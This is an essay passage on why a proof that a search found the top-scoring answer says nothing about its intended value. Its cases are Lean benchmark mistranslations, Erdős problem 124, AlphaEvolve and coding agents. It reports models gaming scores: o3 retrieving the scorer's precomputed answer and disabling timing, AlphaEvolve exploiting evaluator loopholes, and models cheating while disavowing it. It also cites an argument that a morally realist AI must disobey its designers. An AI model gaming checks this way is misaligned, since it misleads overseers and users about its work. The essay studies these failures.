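Bill Hibbard had proposed an AI that makes people happy. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligent AI built around a network trained to recognise smiling faces would fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that such an AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) recounts this exchange and sides with Hibbard. He calls it incoherent to suppose that an unstoppable intelligence would pursue human happiness by doing things to people violently against their will.

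The usual reply rests on the *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

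In the notation s(x) = u(m(x)), intelligence of this kind improves the forecast m and the search, and u can be anything. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes Yudkowsky's argument for the thesis, which shows how to build an example. If a system can work out how many paperclips each action would lead to, connecting its answer to whatever controls its actions produces a paperclip maximiser. Such a system might forecast people's horror well, but its score would give that horror no weight. In a note added to his wish essay in 2024, Yudkowsky stressed that his point had always been about what a machine would have to value, not what it could understand.

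*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which nearly any intelligence and goal are compatible in any environment, from a weak one, in which they are compatible in at least one environment. The strong version has counterexamples. In one by Häggström, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximiser gives up its goal, and offers 10^17 paperclips if it does. Giving up the goal therefore produces more paperclips than keeping it.

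Both versions concern what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people for defending this modest claim and then moving to a much bolder one about the AI that developers are likely to build. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that it is easy to give a system a chosen goal. The argument about optimality needs only the careful version in Tarsney's (2025) *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

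Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for means-ends reasoning but deny it for general intelligence, which in humans includes reflecting on goals and revising them. Their imaginary Go program can work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off. They see no principled reason why it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider that thought and reject it. Comparing two goals requires a standard, and the program's only standard is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead will judge each choice by how many paperclips it leads to, and will usually keep its goal. Häggström admits that this reasoning would fail if three contested doctrines were all true: that there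 is an objective morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that discovering it compels the agent to act on it. He doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

Even that combination would not link the score to the intended value, because objective morality might require something that people don't want. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow the objective values whatever its designers want, and must disobey its designers where the two conflict. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that obeyed it would have strong reasons to convert all matter, including human brains, into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

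More recent critics rely on evidence about language models. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours in order to test drugs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, answers that errors this crude are plausible if designers have to hard-code the goal, but that we can't assume them in systems that understand morality and instructions. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do such a thing, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models at all, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He adds that an intelligence without such values would face too many possibilities to tell which mattered.

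Both may be right that training on human text brings a system's choices closer to what people want. If so, the link between s and V comes from the training data, not the quality of the search. Thorstad's question to GPT-4o is also a weak test, because models sometimes cheat even when they evidently understand what people meant. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models showed that they knew users didn't want this, and they disavowed cheating when METR asked them about it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports reasoning in which models acknowledge the rules of a game, dismiss legitimate options and then cheat. A model that had cheated once in a run almost always cheated again.

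Loosemore has a better argument than the charge of stupidity. He argues that an intelligent system would know that its reasoning can go wrong, and that its programmers' protests are evidence that it has. But if the score counts smiling faces, the protests show that the programmers wanted something else, not that the system has miscounted. This can change the system's choice only if the score depends on what the programmers want.

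### Scoring by what the designers want

Perhaps the score should be "what the designers want", which would make s equal to V by definition and e equal to zero. Yudkowsky accepts the principle. He argues that the only safe genie is one that shares all of the wisher's criteria, and that the wisher need only tell such a genie "I wish for you to do what I should wish for".

But a system has to estimate V from instructions, ratings or other behaviour, and the search then maximises the estimate. The bound applies as before, with e as the largest error in the estimate. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt as a "lossy projection" of what the user has in mind. The prompt leaves out requirements the user never stated and alternatives the user rejected without recording why. In an example from *AIs as Modern Genies*, a company tells an AI agent to clear a backlog of insurance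 claims, and the agent denies them all. The article proposes a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. Computing it would still require someone to judge what the person meant.

A system could also check its plans with its designers. Loosemore suggests "checking code" that compares the system's goals with the programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had also considered such code, and worried that a system told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so most effectively by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a system that must check before acting would rewire anyone before asking.

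Each of them is right about a different design. If approval adds points to the score, manipulating the programmers is one more way to get those points, just as the beam was a way to avoid the Regret Button. If the designers instead make approval a condition, X contains only plans the programmers have already approved, which excludes any plan to rewire them without asking. But the programmers might approve a plan without noticing its harm, so V and the score can still differ on the remaining plans.

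One advantage of the proposal is that an estimate of V can improve as evidence comes in, whereas the error in a fixed score remains. Methods for learning an objective from people rely on this. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* adds that if a system learns gradually, developers can let it learn what people want and then use that knowledge to set its goal. But if its abilities might grow suddenly and unpredictably, they have to fix the goal before it learns, so they can't use its understanding.

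### People without a settled intended value

V may not exist in the form the argument assumes, and if it doesn't, there can be no loss in V. Heylighen points out that people are unaware of many of their own values, that these values conflict, and that nobody has fixed weights for them. Even with a list of 24 criteria for choosing a product, it would be unclear how to measure elegance, or whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times. Bostrom suggests that people let their final goals drift partly because they don't know exactly what those goals are, and Häggström considers it debatable whether humans have final goals at all.

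The argument can do without a single V. Suppose that what people have settled so far is compatible with several value functions. If s is within e of every one of them, then the loss is at most 2e + d by each of them. But the error can no longer be as small as we like. If two of the functions, V₁ and V₂, differ by g on some candidate, then

g = |V₁(x) − V₂(x)| ≤ |V₁(x) − s(x)| + |s(x) − V₂(x)| ≤ 2e,

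so e is at least g/2, and the bound can't fall below g even when the search is perfect.

Suppose one resident of the robot's building thinks that breaking the vase is as bad as a 20-minute delay, and another doesn't care about it. They value route A at −24 and −4 respectively, so g is 20. If the designer scores route A at the midpoint, −14, then e is 10 and the bound is 20. The robot then takes route B, which is the best route for the first resident and only 2 minutes worse than route A for the second. If the designer had sided with the second resident, the robot would have taken route A, and the first resident would have lost 18. These losses are within the bound, and the compromise looks sensible, but the designer had to choose it.

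A score can't be wrong about a comparison on which people have no view at all, so the thesis doesn't apply there. It still applies to the many comparisons that people have settled. In the story of the Outcome Pump, for example, nobody needs a complete theory of value to know that the mother should survive.

### The version that survives

The thesis that survives these objections is that, for every set X of two or more candidates and every score s, a proof that x* has the highest score is consistent with x* having the lowest intended value. Concluding anything about the intended value of x* requires a premise about how s and V are related on X, and the proof does not supply one.

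This is a claim about what follows from a proof. It doesn't imply that good scores are hard to write, since the premise is obviously true for a player who only wants to win at chess. It also doesn't imply that powerful AI systems will have strange goals, because that depends on how people build and train them. A proof of optimality can still be useful when there are good grounds for thinking that e is small, because it limits the possible loss to 2e. Those grounds have to cover the candidate that the search returned, so a good average over the other 999 isn't enough.

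## Proof checkers and program evaluators: exact scores that miss the intention

A proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs, comes close to an ideal score. Each candidate proof scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't, so a search that finds a passing proof has reached the maximum. The checker doesn't rely on ratings, samples or forecasts. But before the search can start, a person or a language model has to translate the question into the checker's formal language, and a valid proof of a bad translation can leave the original question unanswered.

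### What the Lean kernel certifies

Lean is a proof assistant with a large shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. Users write a formal statement and then a proof, usually with the help of *tactics*, which are small programs that construct parts of the proof. Lean's *kernel* checks the finished proof, so it normally catches any mistake a tactic makes.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the five steps by which an AI system earns a point on a test of theorem proving. Someone poses a problem in ordinary mathematical language, and someone translates it into Lean. The AI system writes a proof, Lean's kernel accepts or rejects it, and an evaluation program adds up the results. The kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the Lean statement. It can't detect a mistake in the original problem, the translation or the counting.

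### A subtraction that stops at zero

Lean requires every function to return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns values where ordinary mathematics has none. Dividing 2 by 0 gives 0, and so does taking the real square root of −1. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so subtracting 3 from 2 as natural numbers also gives 0.

One problem in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems, concerns two sets. M contains the numbers a² + 1 and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b can be any positive whole numbers. The task is to show that N contains all of M and at least one other number. This is easy to prove by hand, because b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1. Setting b = a + 2 gives every member of M, and setting b = 2 gives 1, which is not in M.

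The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout. Lean works out b² − 4b first, and the result is 0 whenever 4b is larger than b².

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

The set M is still 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, but N has lost 1 and 2. The Lean statement is now false, since M contains 2 and N does not. N is instead contained in M. The formula looks the same as the one in the textbook, and Lean gives no warning because the statement is legal. Declaring the numbers to be integers would fix the error.

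Missing hypotheses are another common fault, and their effects are harder to predict. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. The exercise is to show that, for any linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V, there is a subspace U that meets the null space of T only at zero and that T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version also allows V to be infinite-dimensional. The statement is still true, because the axiom of choice, which Mathlib uses, guarantees that the null space has a complement, and any complement will serve as U. The paper therefore appears to be mistaken in calling the missing condition essential. Although the Lean statement is unfaithful, proving it would also solve the exercise.

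Leaving out an assumption generally makes a theorem stronger, and so either harder to prove or false, while leaving out part of the conclusion makes it weaker. In a 1983 Olympiad problem, contestants must prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds. Some Lean versions include only the inequality.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for faults in five widely used Lean benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Other groups have corrected, ported or repackaged some of these, so the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 statements. Some of the checkers look for risky patterns, such as a division, then try to prove each one harmless, for instance because the divisor can't be zero, and report a finding if they can't. Others look for values that disprove a statement, for contradictory assumptions,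 and for statements that a file declares true without proof.

The checkers reported 4,833 findings across 10,318 statements, and could mechanically certify the fault in 398 of them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against reading the counts as error rates, so they don't show that nearly half of the statements are faulty. The same problem can appear in several versions, and one statement can trigger several checkers. Two versions of miniF2F contain the same statements divided differently into training and test sets, and each adds 74 findings to the total. Many findings are false alarms, because a statement can exclude a zero divisor in a way that the checker doesn't detect. The checkers also miss many bad translations, because they can't compare a statement with the problem it came from.

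More than half of the certified faults, 208 of 398, are in ProverBench, which has 199 findings for statements that its files assert without proof. A prover could prove such a statement just by citing it. This is a serious fault in a test, but it doesn't show that the statement mistranslates its problem.

A smaller audit gives a better idea of how often translations go wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open research problems. Its maintainers re-examined a fixed set of 100 statements that are not open problems and found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven of the 14 were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. This collection requires human review of every contribution, so a less carefully reviewed one could well have a higher error rate.

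Faults in a benchmark's statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but they solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions, respectively. In ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the exercises they were based on, which raised scores, and pass rates fell when the researchers tested provers on a corrected version. Both kinds of fault can occur in one benchmark and partly cancel out, so the total can look plausible while the results on individual problems are misleading.

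The counting can fail too. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a tactic called "apply?" could leave a gap in a proof without the usual warning. If a certain other error also occurred, Lean reported success without sending the theorem to the kernel. At least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed this way.

### Erdős problem 124

Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than 1,100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Formalization of Erdős problems* (Alexeev, 2025), a guest post on the Xena Project blog, Boris Alexeev describes giving several of the open ones to Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, on a Friday night in November 2025. By the next morning, Aristotle had found a Lean proof for problem 124, which Erdős had listed as open in two collections published in 1997.

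The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers, the bases, each at least 3. If we subtract 1 from each base, take the reciprocals and add them up, the total must be at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

The answer depends on whether the zeroth power counts. If it does, every base supplies a 1, and a known result called Brown's criterion solves the problem. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the powers in increasing order, with repeats, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Suppose the terms up to some point add up to S and can make every number from 0 to S. If the next term, x, is at most S + 1, then adding it to the set makes every number up to S + x possible.

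It remains to show that x never exceeds S + 1. For each base d, let dᵐ be the first power that we have not yet included, so that dᵐ ≥ x. The earlier powers of d add up to

(dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this over all the bases gives S ≥ x − 1, because the reciprocals total at least 1. So every positive whole number is a sum of the required kind.

Without the 1s, the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and the argument fails at the first term. No numbers on the list add up to 1, 2 or 5, so the question about sufficiently large numbers is no longer trivial. Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li posed this harder version in 1996. It allows only powers with exponents at or above a chosen minimum, which is at least 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor. Aristotle proved Erdős's 1997 version, which left out the restriction on powers.

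Nobody knows whether Erdős left it out by mistake. Alexeev thinks Erdős probably intended a different formulation. Bloom discussed the result in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum. He confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. He suggested that Erdős might have had the hard version in mind and miswritten it, but called this speculation. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it.

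In the same thread Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement before everyone got excited. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement did contain an unintended extra hypothesis, although Aristotle's proof didn't rely on it. The problem had changed twice, first between what Erdős had in mind and his 1997 text, and again between that text and Lean. The collection now states the two versions as separate theorems. As of May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the page that documents them, credited the proof of the easy version to Alexeev using Aristotle and listed the hard version as a conjecture.

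### Checking a short statement instead of a long proof

Defenders of formal proof can reply that a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so people can concentrate on reading the statement and let the machine check the proof.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme case so far. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper, and that the proof exists only as Lean code. The proof is 17 million lines long, but Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis takes only a few. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part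 of s is 1/2. It has to exclude 1 because Lean gives the zeta function a value there, although the function has none in ordinary mathematics.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the checks that followed. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code. Community members copied the statement into a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Several proof checkers, some written by outside contributors and in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, without anyone having to read the 17 million lines.

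Other major results of 2026 had a similar advantage. *Formal Conjectures* describes a collection that already contained statements of the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, and the Hopf problem, which is whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. Mathematicians announced a counterexample to the first and a positive answer to the second, and formal proofs then confirmed both results using the existing statements. Because the statements came first, nobody could have adjusted them to suit the proofs.

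OpenAI likewise used the collection's statement for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, changing only details such as imports and notation. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. This establishes two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem, the two that allow a force. The statement is official and the proof is correct, but the proof doesn't settle whether a flow can break down without an outside force, which might be what someone mainly wanted to know.

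So the reply holds up well for famous problems with short statements and many expert readers. It is weaker where the statement depends on new definitions, because readers have to check those too. Mathematicians have many chances to notice a mistake in Mathlib's zeta function because other theorems already use it. But the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another famous problem, is that two quantities are equal, and Buzzard pointed out in November 2025 that Mathlib defined neither of them. Anyone who wanted to state the conjecture in Lean would have had to define both first.

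Short statements can also contain errors that are easy to miss. Alexeev found a Lean version of problem 480 with m ≠ 0 where it should have had n ≠ 0. Problem 56 lacked a hypothesis that mathematicians had taken for granted. Its published counterexample has a parameter of 212, but Aristotle found a trivial one with numbers as small as 2. The 1997 version of problem 124 went unquestioned for 28 years, even though it is only a sentence or two long. Bloom doubts that anyone had thought about it seriously. The statements in a benchmark of thousands are unlikely to get much attention each, either.

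Software can do some of the reading. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to compare 92 problems with their Lean versions. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled faults, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so a person still had to go through them. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) have a language model write claims that should follow from the informal problem and claims that should not. Lean then tests which of them follow from the formal statement. On their own benchmark, this caught 89.6% of unfaithful statements and raised false alarms on 3.0% of faithful ones. Checking only that Lean could read the statement caught 41.2%, and a language model acting as judge caught 63.3%. But the method takes the informal text as its standard, so it would not have revealed the restriction missing from Erdős's 1997 text.

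### Programs that search for mathematical objects

Many mathematical questions ask for an object, such as a dense packing or a small set with some property, and a program can score a proposed object by measuring it. Google's AlphaEvolve has two main parts. The *generator* is a language model that edits some of the higher-scoring programs found so far to make new ones. The *evaluator* is code, usually written by the user, that runs each new program and gives it a numerical score.

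Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They mostly used it in a mode where each program is a search method. The program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a quick search through millions of objects. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems and improved on them in several.

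The researchers also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the setup. Sometimes it took advantage of unreliable answers from cheap language models. In other cases, the evaluator was supposed to enforce a condition everywhere, such as a function being positive, but tested it only at selected points.

A made-up example shows how a search finds such a gap. Suppose a program may choose numbers a and t for the function

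f(x) = (x − a)² − t,

where f must not be negative anywhere between 0 and 1, a must lie in the same range, and the score is t. The lowest value of f is −t, at x = a, so the best legitimate score is 0. Now suppose the evaluator tests only x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It will accept a = 0.45 and t = 0.0025, because the nearest test points are 0.05 away and 0.05² = 0.0025. The function is negative at 0.45, where the evaluator doesn't test it. If the test points are ten times closer together, the possible gain shrinks to 0.000025 but doesn't disappear. The search needs no information about the evaluator's code to find this. It only has to try different values of a and keep the ones that permit a larger t, and these lie midway between test points. An evaluator that calculated the minimum of f exactly would close the gap.

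A proof can also close such a gap. One of the 67 problems is to find small *Kakeya sets* in finite spaces built from a prime number. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction. The evaluator could test a construction on many primes, but the researchers wanted one that works for infinitely many. In three dimensions, a second Google system, Deep Think, proved a formula for the size of AlphaEvolve's sets, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four and five dimensions, the researchers had to check Deep Think's proofs by hand.

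Sometimes a less exact score is the better choice. To find an arrangement of cylinders that all touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues could have scored each arrangement by the number of touching cylinders. They used a score based on the distances between cylinders instead, and the search became faster and more successful. That score helps the search by rewarding arrangements where cylinders nearly touch, but somebody still has to check that the cylinders in the final arrangement do touch.

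### Eleven attempts at a score

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) records in detail what it took to get a score right. The paper concerns *singularities*, points where a shape defined by equations crosses itself or is otherwise not smooth. Geometers remove them by repeating an operation called a *blow-up*. To prove that the process ends, they look for a *ranking function*, which assigns each singularity a value that keeps falling and can't fall forever. They have such functions for ordinary number systems. In systems of *positive characteristic*, where adding p copies of 1 gives 0, the general problem was still open in four or more dimensions when Bérczi wrote.

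Bérczi built a simplified simulator of the process and described each state by 26 numbers. AlphaEvolve had to find a function that turns these numbers into a suitable rank. The evaluator ran the simulator on a list of test singularities and counted how often the rank broke the rules. The roughly eleven runs lasted from 3 hours to 2 days each, and Bérczi repaired the setup between them.

In the first few runs, the ranking functions exploited information that acts as a clock, such as the number of "exceptional divisors", which blow-ups leave behind. This number grows as the process goes on, so its negative falls whether or not the singularity is getting simpler. Bérczi restricted the inputs and made the evaluator run each function twice to check that the same input gave the same rank.

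The score was also too strict at first, because the evaluator required the rank to fall at every step. In positive characteristic, even sensible measures can stall or rise for a while, so this rule rejected promising functions. Bérczi replaced it with a rule that the best rank so far must improve at least once every five steps. The first list of tests was also too varied, with 84 singularities from several characteristics and dimensions. The best function solved only 14 of them and broke the rule 1,668 times. Bérczi then concentrated on characteristic 3 and dimension 4.

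On a new list of 71 singularities, AlphaEvolve found a function with no violations. A later run produced a version that gives five whole numbers and compares them in dictionary order, so that the second number matters only if the first is tied, and so on. It also had a perfect score on all 71. GPT-5.2 Pro then found a singularity outside the list on which this version fails:

z³ + x¹² + y⁶ + w⁹y⁴ + x⁹y⁸w¹⁰ = 0.

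The rank soon reaches (3, 915, 522, 5000, 220) and then does not improve on that for five steps. At one of those steps it is (3, 999, 511, 4770, 210). The last three numbers are lower than before, but the second, which takes precedence over them, has risen from 915 to 999.

Bérczi added this case and other difficult ones, bringing the list to 100. Starting from the old function, AlphaEvolve took about four hours to find a new one with no violations on any of them. Bérczi conjectures that the new function works more generally. A perfect score on 100 cases doesn't prove this, just as a perfect score on 71 didn't, but it is better evidence because the list now includes the case on which the earlier function failed. The simulator is also only a toy version of the real process.

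The final function also uses information about exceptional divisors, and one of its five numbers tends to fall as the divisors accumulate. Bérczi accepts this because genuine methods for removing singularities also record earlier blow-ups this way. Someone had to know geometry to decide which uses of the information were cheating, and the evaluator could only enforce that decision.

### Coding agents and their tests

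A software test suite runs a program on selected inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so, like any check at selected points, it can miss errors elsewhere. AI agents that write code can also interfere with the tests. In a 2025 study of such reward hacking, METR found that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks, METR found 8 cases in 1,087 runs (less than 1%).

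The difference probably arose largely because o3 could see the full scoring code in the RE-Bench tasks. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program instead found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, returned it, and disabled a feature that the code needed to time the program properly. The program was useless outside the test. These figures are for one model from early 2025, so they show that the problem can be common, but not how common it is now.

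### Using search to find faults in a score

A search that exploits faults in a score is also good at finding them. In the earlier example with a thousand candidates, the search picked the one that the score overrated, and anyone who looked at that candidate would have discovered the fault.

*Formal Conjectures* describes a collection whose maintainers regularly use AlphaProof to try to prove and disprove its statements. When people inspect the results, they mostly find bad translations. These runs and human reviewers have helped the project fix 291 unfaithful statements. Some of the corrections have improved the original problems. Erdős problem 978 asked whether certain polynomials take infinitely many values that are not divisible by high powers of primes. Attempts to formalise it showed that the question needed several extra conditions, including one to exclude polynomials whose values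 are all divisible by such a power. Alexeev reports that AlphaProof's counterexamples often led people to change the problem it had just solved. As a result, none of the Lean solutions on Bloom's site at the time came from AlphaProof.

Proof search is better at revealing faults that make a statement too easy than faults that make it impossible to prove. When a statement is too easy, a prover will probably find a suspiciously short proof, as Aristotle did for problem 124. A prover may fail on an impossible statement, but that only makes the problem look hard. In the audit, two provers failed on all 20 impossible statements without any sign that the statements were faulty. Provers that also look for disproofs can catch some of these statements, but only the ones they are able to disprove.

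The method also requires someone who knows what the score was meant to measure to examine the result before anyone relies on it. Alexeev and Bérczi could let the search exploit a fault because a bad result wasted only a few hours or days of computing. A company that deploys an agent's code as soon as it passes the tests may discover the fault only when the code fails for customers.

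## Telling search errors from scoring errors: translation and robot planning

When an optimising system returns a bad answer, its developers need to know whether to strengthen the search or improve the score. If they have a good answer from elsewhere, such as a human translation or a recording of someone doing the task, they can often find out. They compute the system's score for the good answer and compare it with the best score among the candidates the search tried. If the good answer scores higher, the search failed, because the system would have chosen that answer over everything it tried. If it doesn't, the score failed, because it ranks a bad answer at least as high as a good one.

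Finding a search error doesn't show that the score ranks the other candidates correctly, or that more search will help. Suppose the parcel robot's search missed routes A and B and returned C, and a caretaker knows about route B. B scores −6 and C scores −9, so the test correctly attributes the failure to the search. But a stronger search would also find route A, which scores −4, and the robot would choose it and break the vase.

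Now suppose the search returned A. B scores lower than A, so the failure counts as a scoring error under the test. But the building might also have a harmless 3-minute route that the search missed. That route would have scored highest, so a better search would have prevented the failure. Each test result holds only for the known answer and the candidates compared with it.

### An exact search for translations

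A neural translation model reads a sentence x and gives a probability for each possible next word of the translation, based on the words so far. A special end marker finishes the translation. The score of a translation y is the logarithm of its probability,

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …,

where the last term is for the end marker. Every term is negative, so scores closer to zero are better. With 32,000 words or word fragments to choose from, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe.

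Most programs therefore use *beam search*, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only a fixed number of them at each step, called the beam width. With a width of 10, it extends each of its 10 unfinished translations by every word in the vocabulary, keeps the 10 results with the highest scores, and repeats until the best one is complete. Beam search can discard the highest-scoring translation if its beginning scores poorly. A width of 1 gives *greedy* search, which always takes the most likely next word.

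Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, added a second stage that makes the search exact. Beam search first finds a complete translation, whose score γ is a lower bound on the best possible score. A depth-first search then extends one unfinished translation as far as it can before trying alternatives. Because every added word lowers the score, the search can drop an unfinished translation as soon as its score falls below γ. When the search completes a translation that scores above γ, it raises γ to the new score. Once no unfinished translations remain, the best complete one has the highest score of all possible translations. As in A*, a bound on the score that any completion of a partial candidate can reach lets the search skip all of its completions.

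Stahlberg and Byrne ran each search on 2,169 English sentences from a standard English-German news test and measured translation quality with BLEU. A BLEU score runs from 0 to 100 and is based on how many of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in a human translation, with a penalty if the translation is too short.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Top-scoring translation missed | Empty translations |
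|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the highest-scoring translation contained no words. BLEU is only a proxy for quality, and a good translation with unusual wording can get a low mark, but a fall from 30.3 to 2.1 almost certainly means that the translations got worse. Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower and still missed the highest-scoring translation for 53.6% of the sentences.

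Stahlberg and Byrne count a search error whenever the search misses the highest-scoring translation. Beam search of width 10 never returned an empty translation, so by their count it made an error on every sentence where the empty translation scored highest. Those sentences account for 51.8 percentage points of the 57.7% search error rate. By the stricter definition from the parcel example, missing the empty translation is luck, like overlooking route A, and not an error, because the empty translation isn't a better one.

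Short translations tend to score higher because each extra word adds a negative term to the score. To offset this, the network has to give the end marker a very low probability until the translation is complete, and evidently that probability isn't low enough. The empty translation had the top score for almost every source sentence of more than 40 words or word fragments. When Stahlberg and Byrne excluded translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the results were only 30% to 50% as long as the source.

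A common fix is *length normalisation*, which divides the score by the number of words. A longer translation can then score higher than its own beginning, so exact search needs a separate lower bound on the score for each length and takes much longer. Stahlberg and Byrne dropped any sentence that took more than a day, which left 48.3% of the test set. On those sentences, beam search had a BLEU score of 37.0. Exact search had 27.2 without normalisation and 36.4 with it, so normalisation recovered most of the loss but still left exact search slightly worse than beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalisation corrects the length without fixing the model. The sentences that finished were probably easier than average, so normalisation may work less well on the rest.

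### Why the empty translation scores so high

One explanation is that the networks estimate length poorly because of their training. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, identified two causes after finding that about half of the translations between German and English were empty with a beam width of 512, although the training data contained none.

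The first is label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct word a probability of 90% instead of 100% and spreads the rest over the vocabulary. This lowers the log-probability of each correct word, and the reductions add up over a long sentence. Without smoothing, the words of a human translation from German to English had an average log-probability of −0.40, so a 20-word translation scores about −8.0, higher than the empty translation's −8.94. With smoothing, the average was −0.51, so the same translation scores −10.2, lower than the empty translation's −9.41. But turning smoothing off only reduced the share of empty translations from 52.5% to 43%.

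The second cause matters more. Every training sentence ends with the same marker, so the network learns to give that marker some probability everywhere, even at the start. Shi and colleagues trained networks with a different end marker for each sentence length. For German-to-English translation, the log-probability of ending immediately fell from −9.41 to −30.7, and the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. But the translations were still only 74% as long as the human ones, so some bias towards short translations remained.

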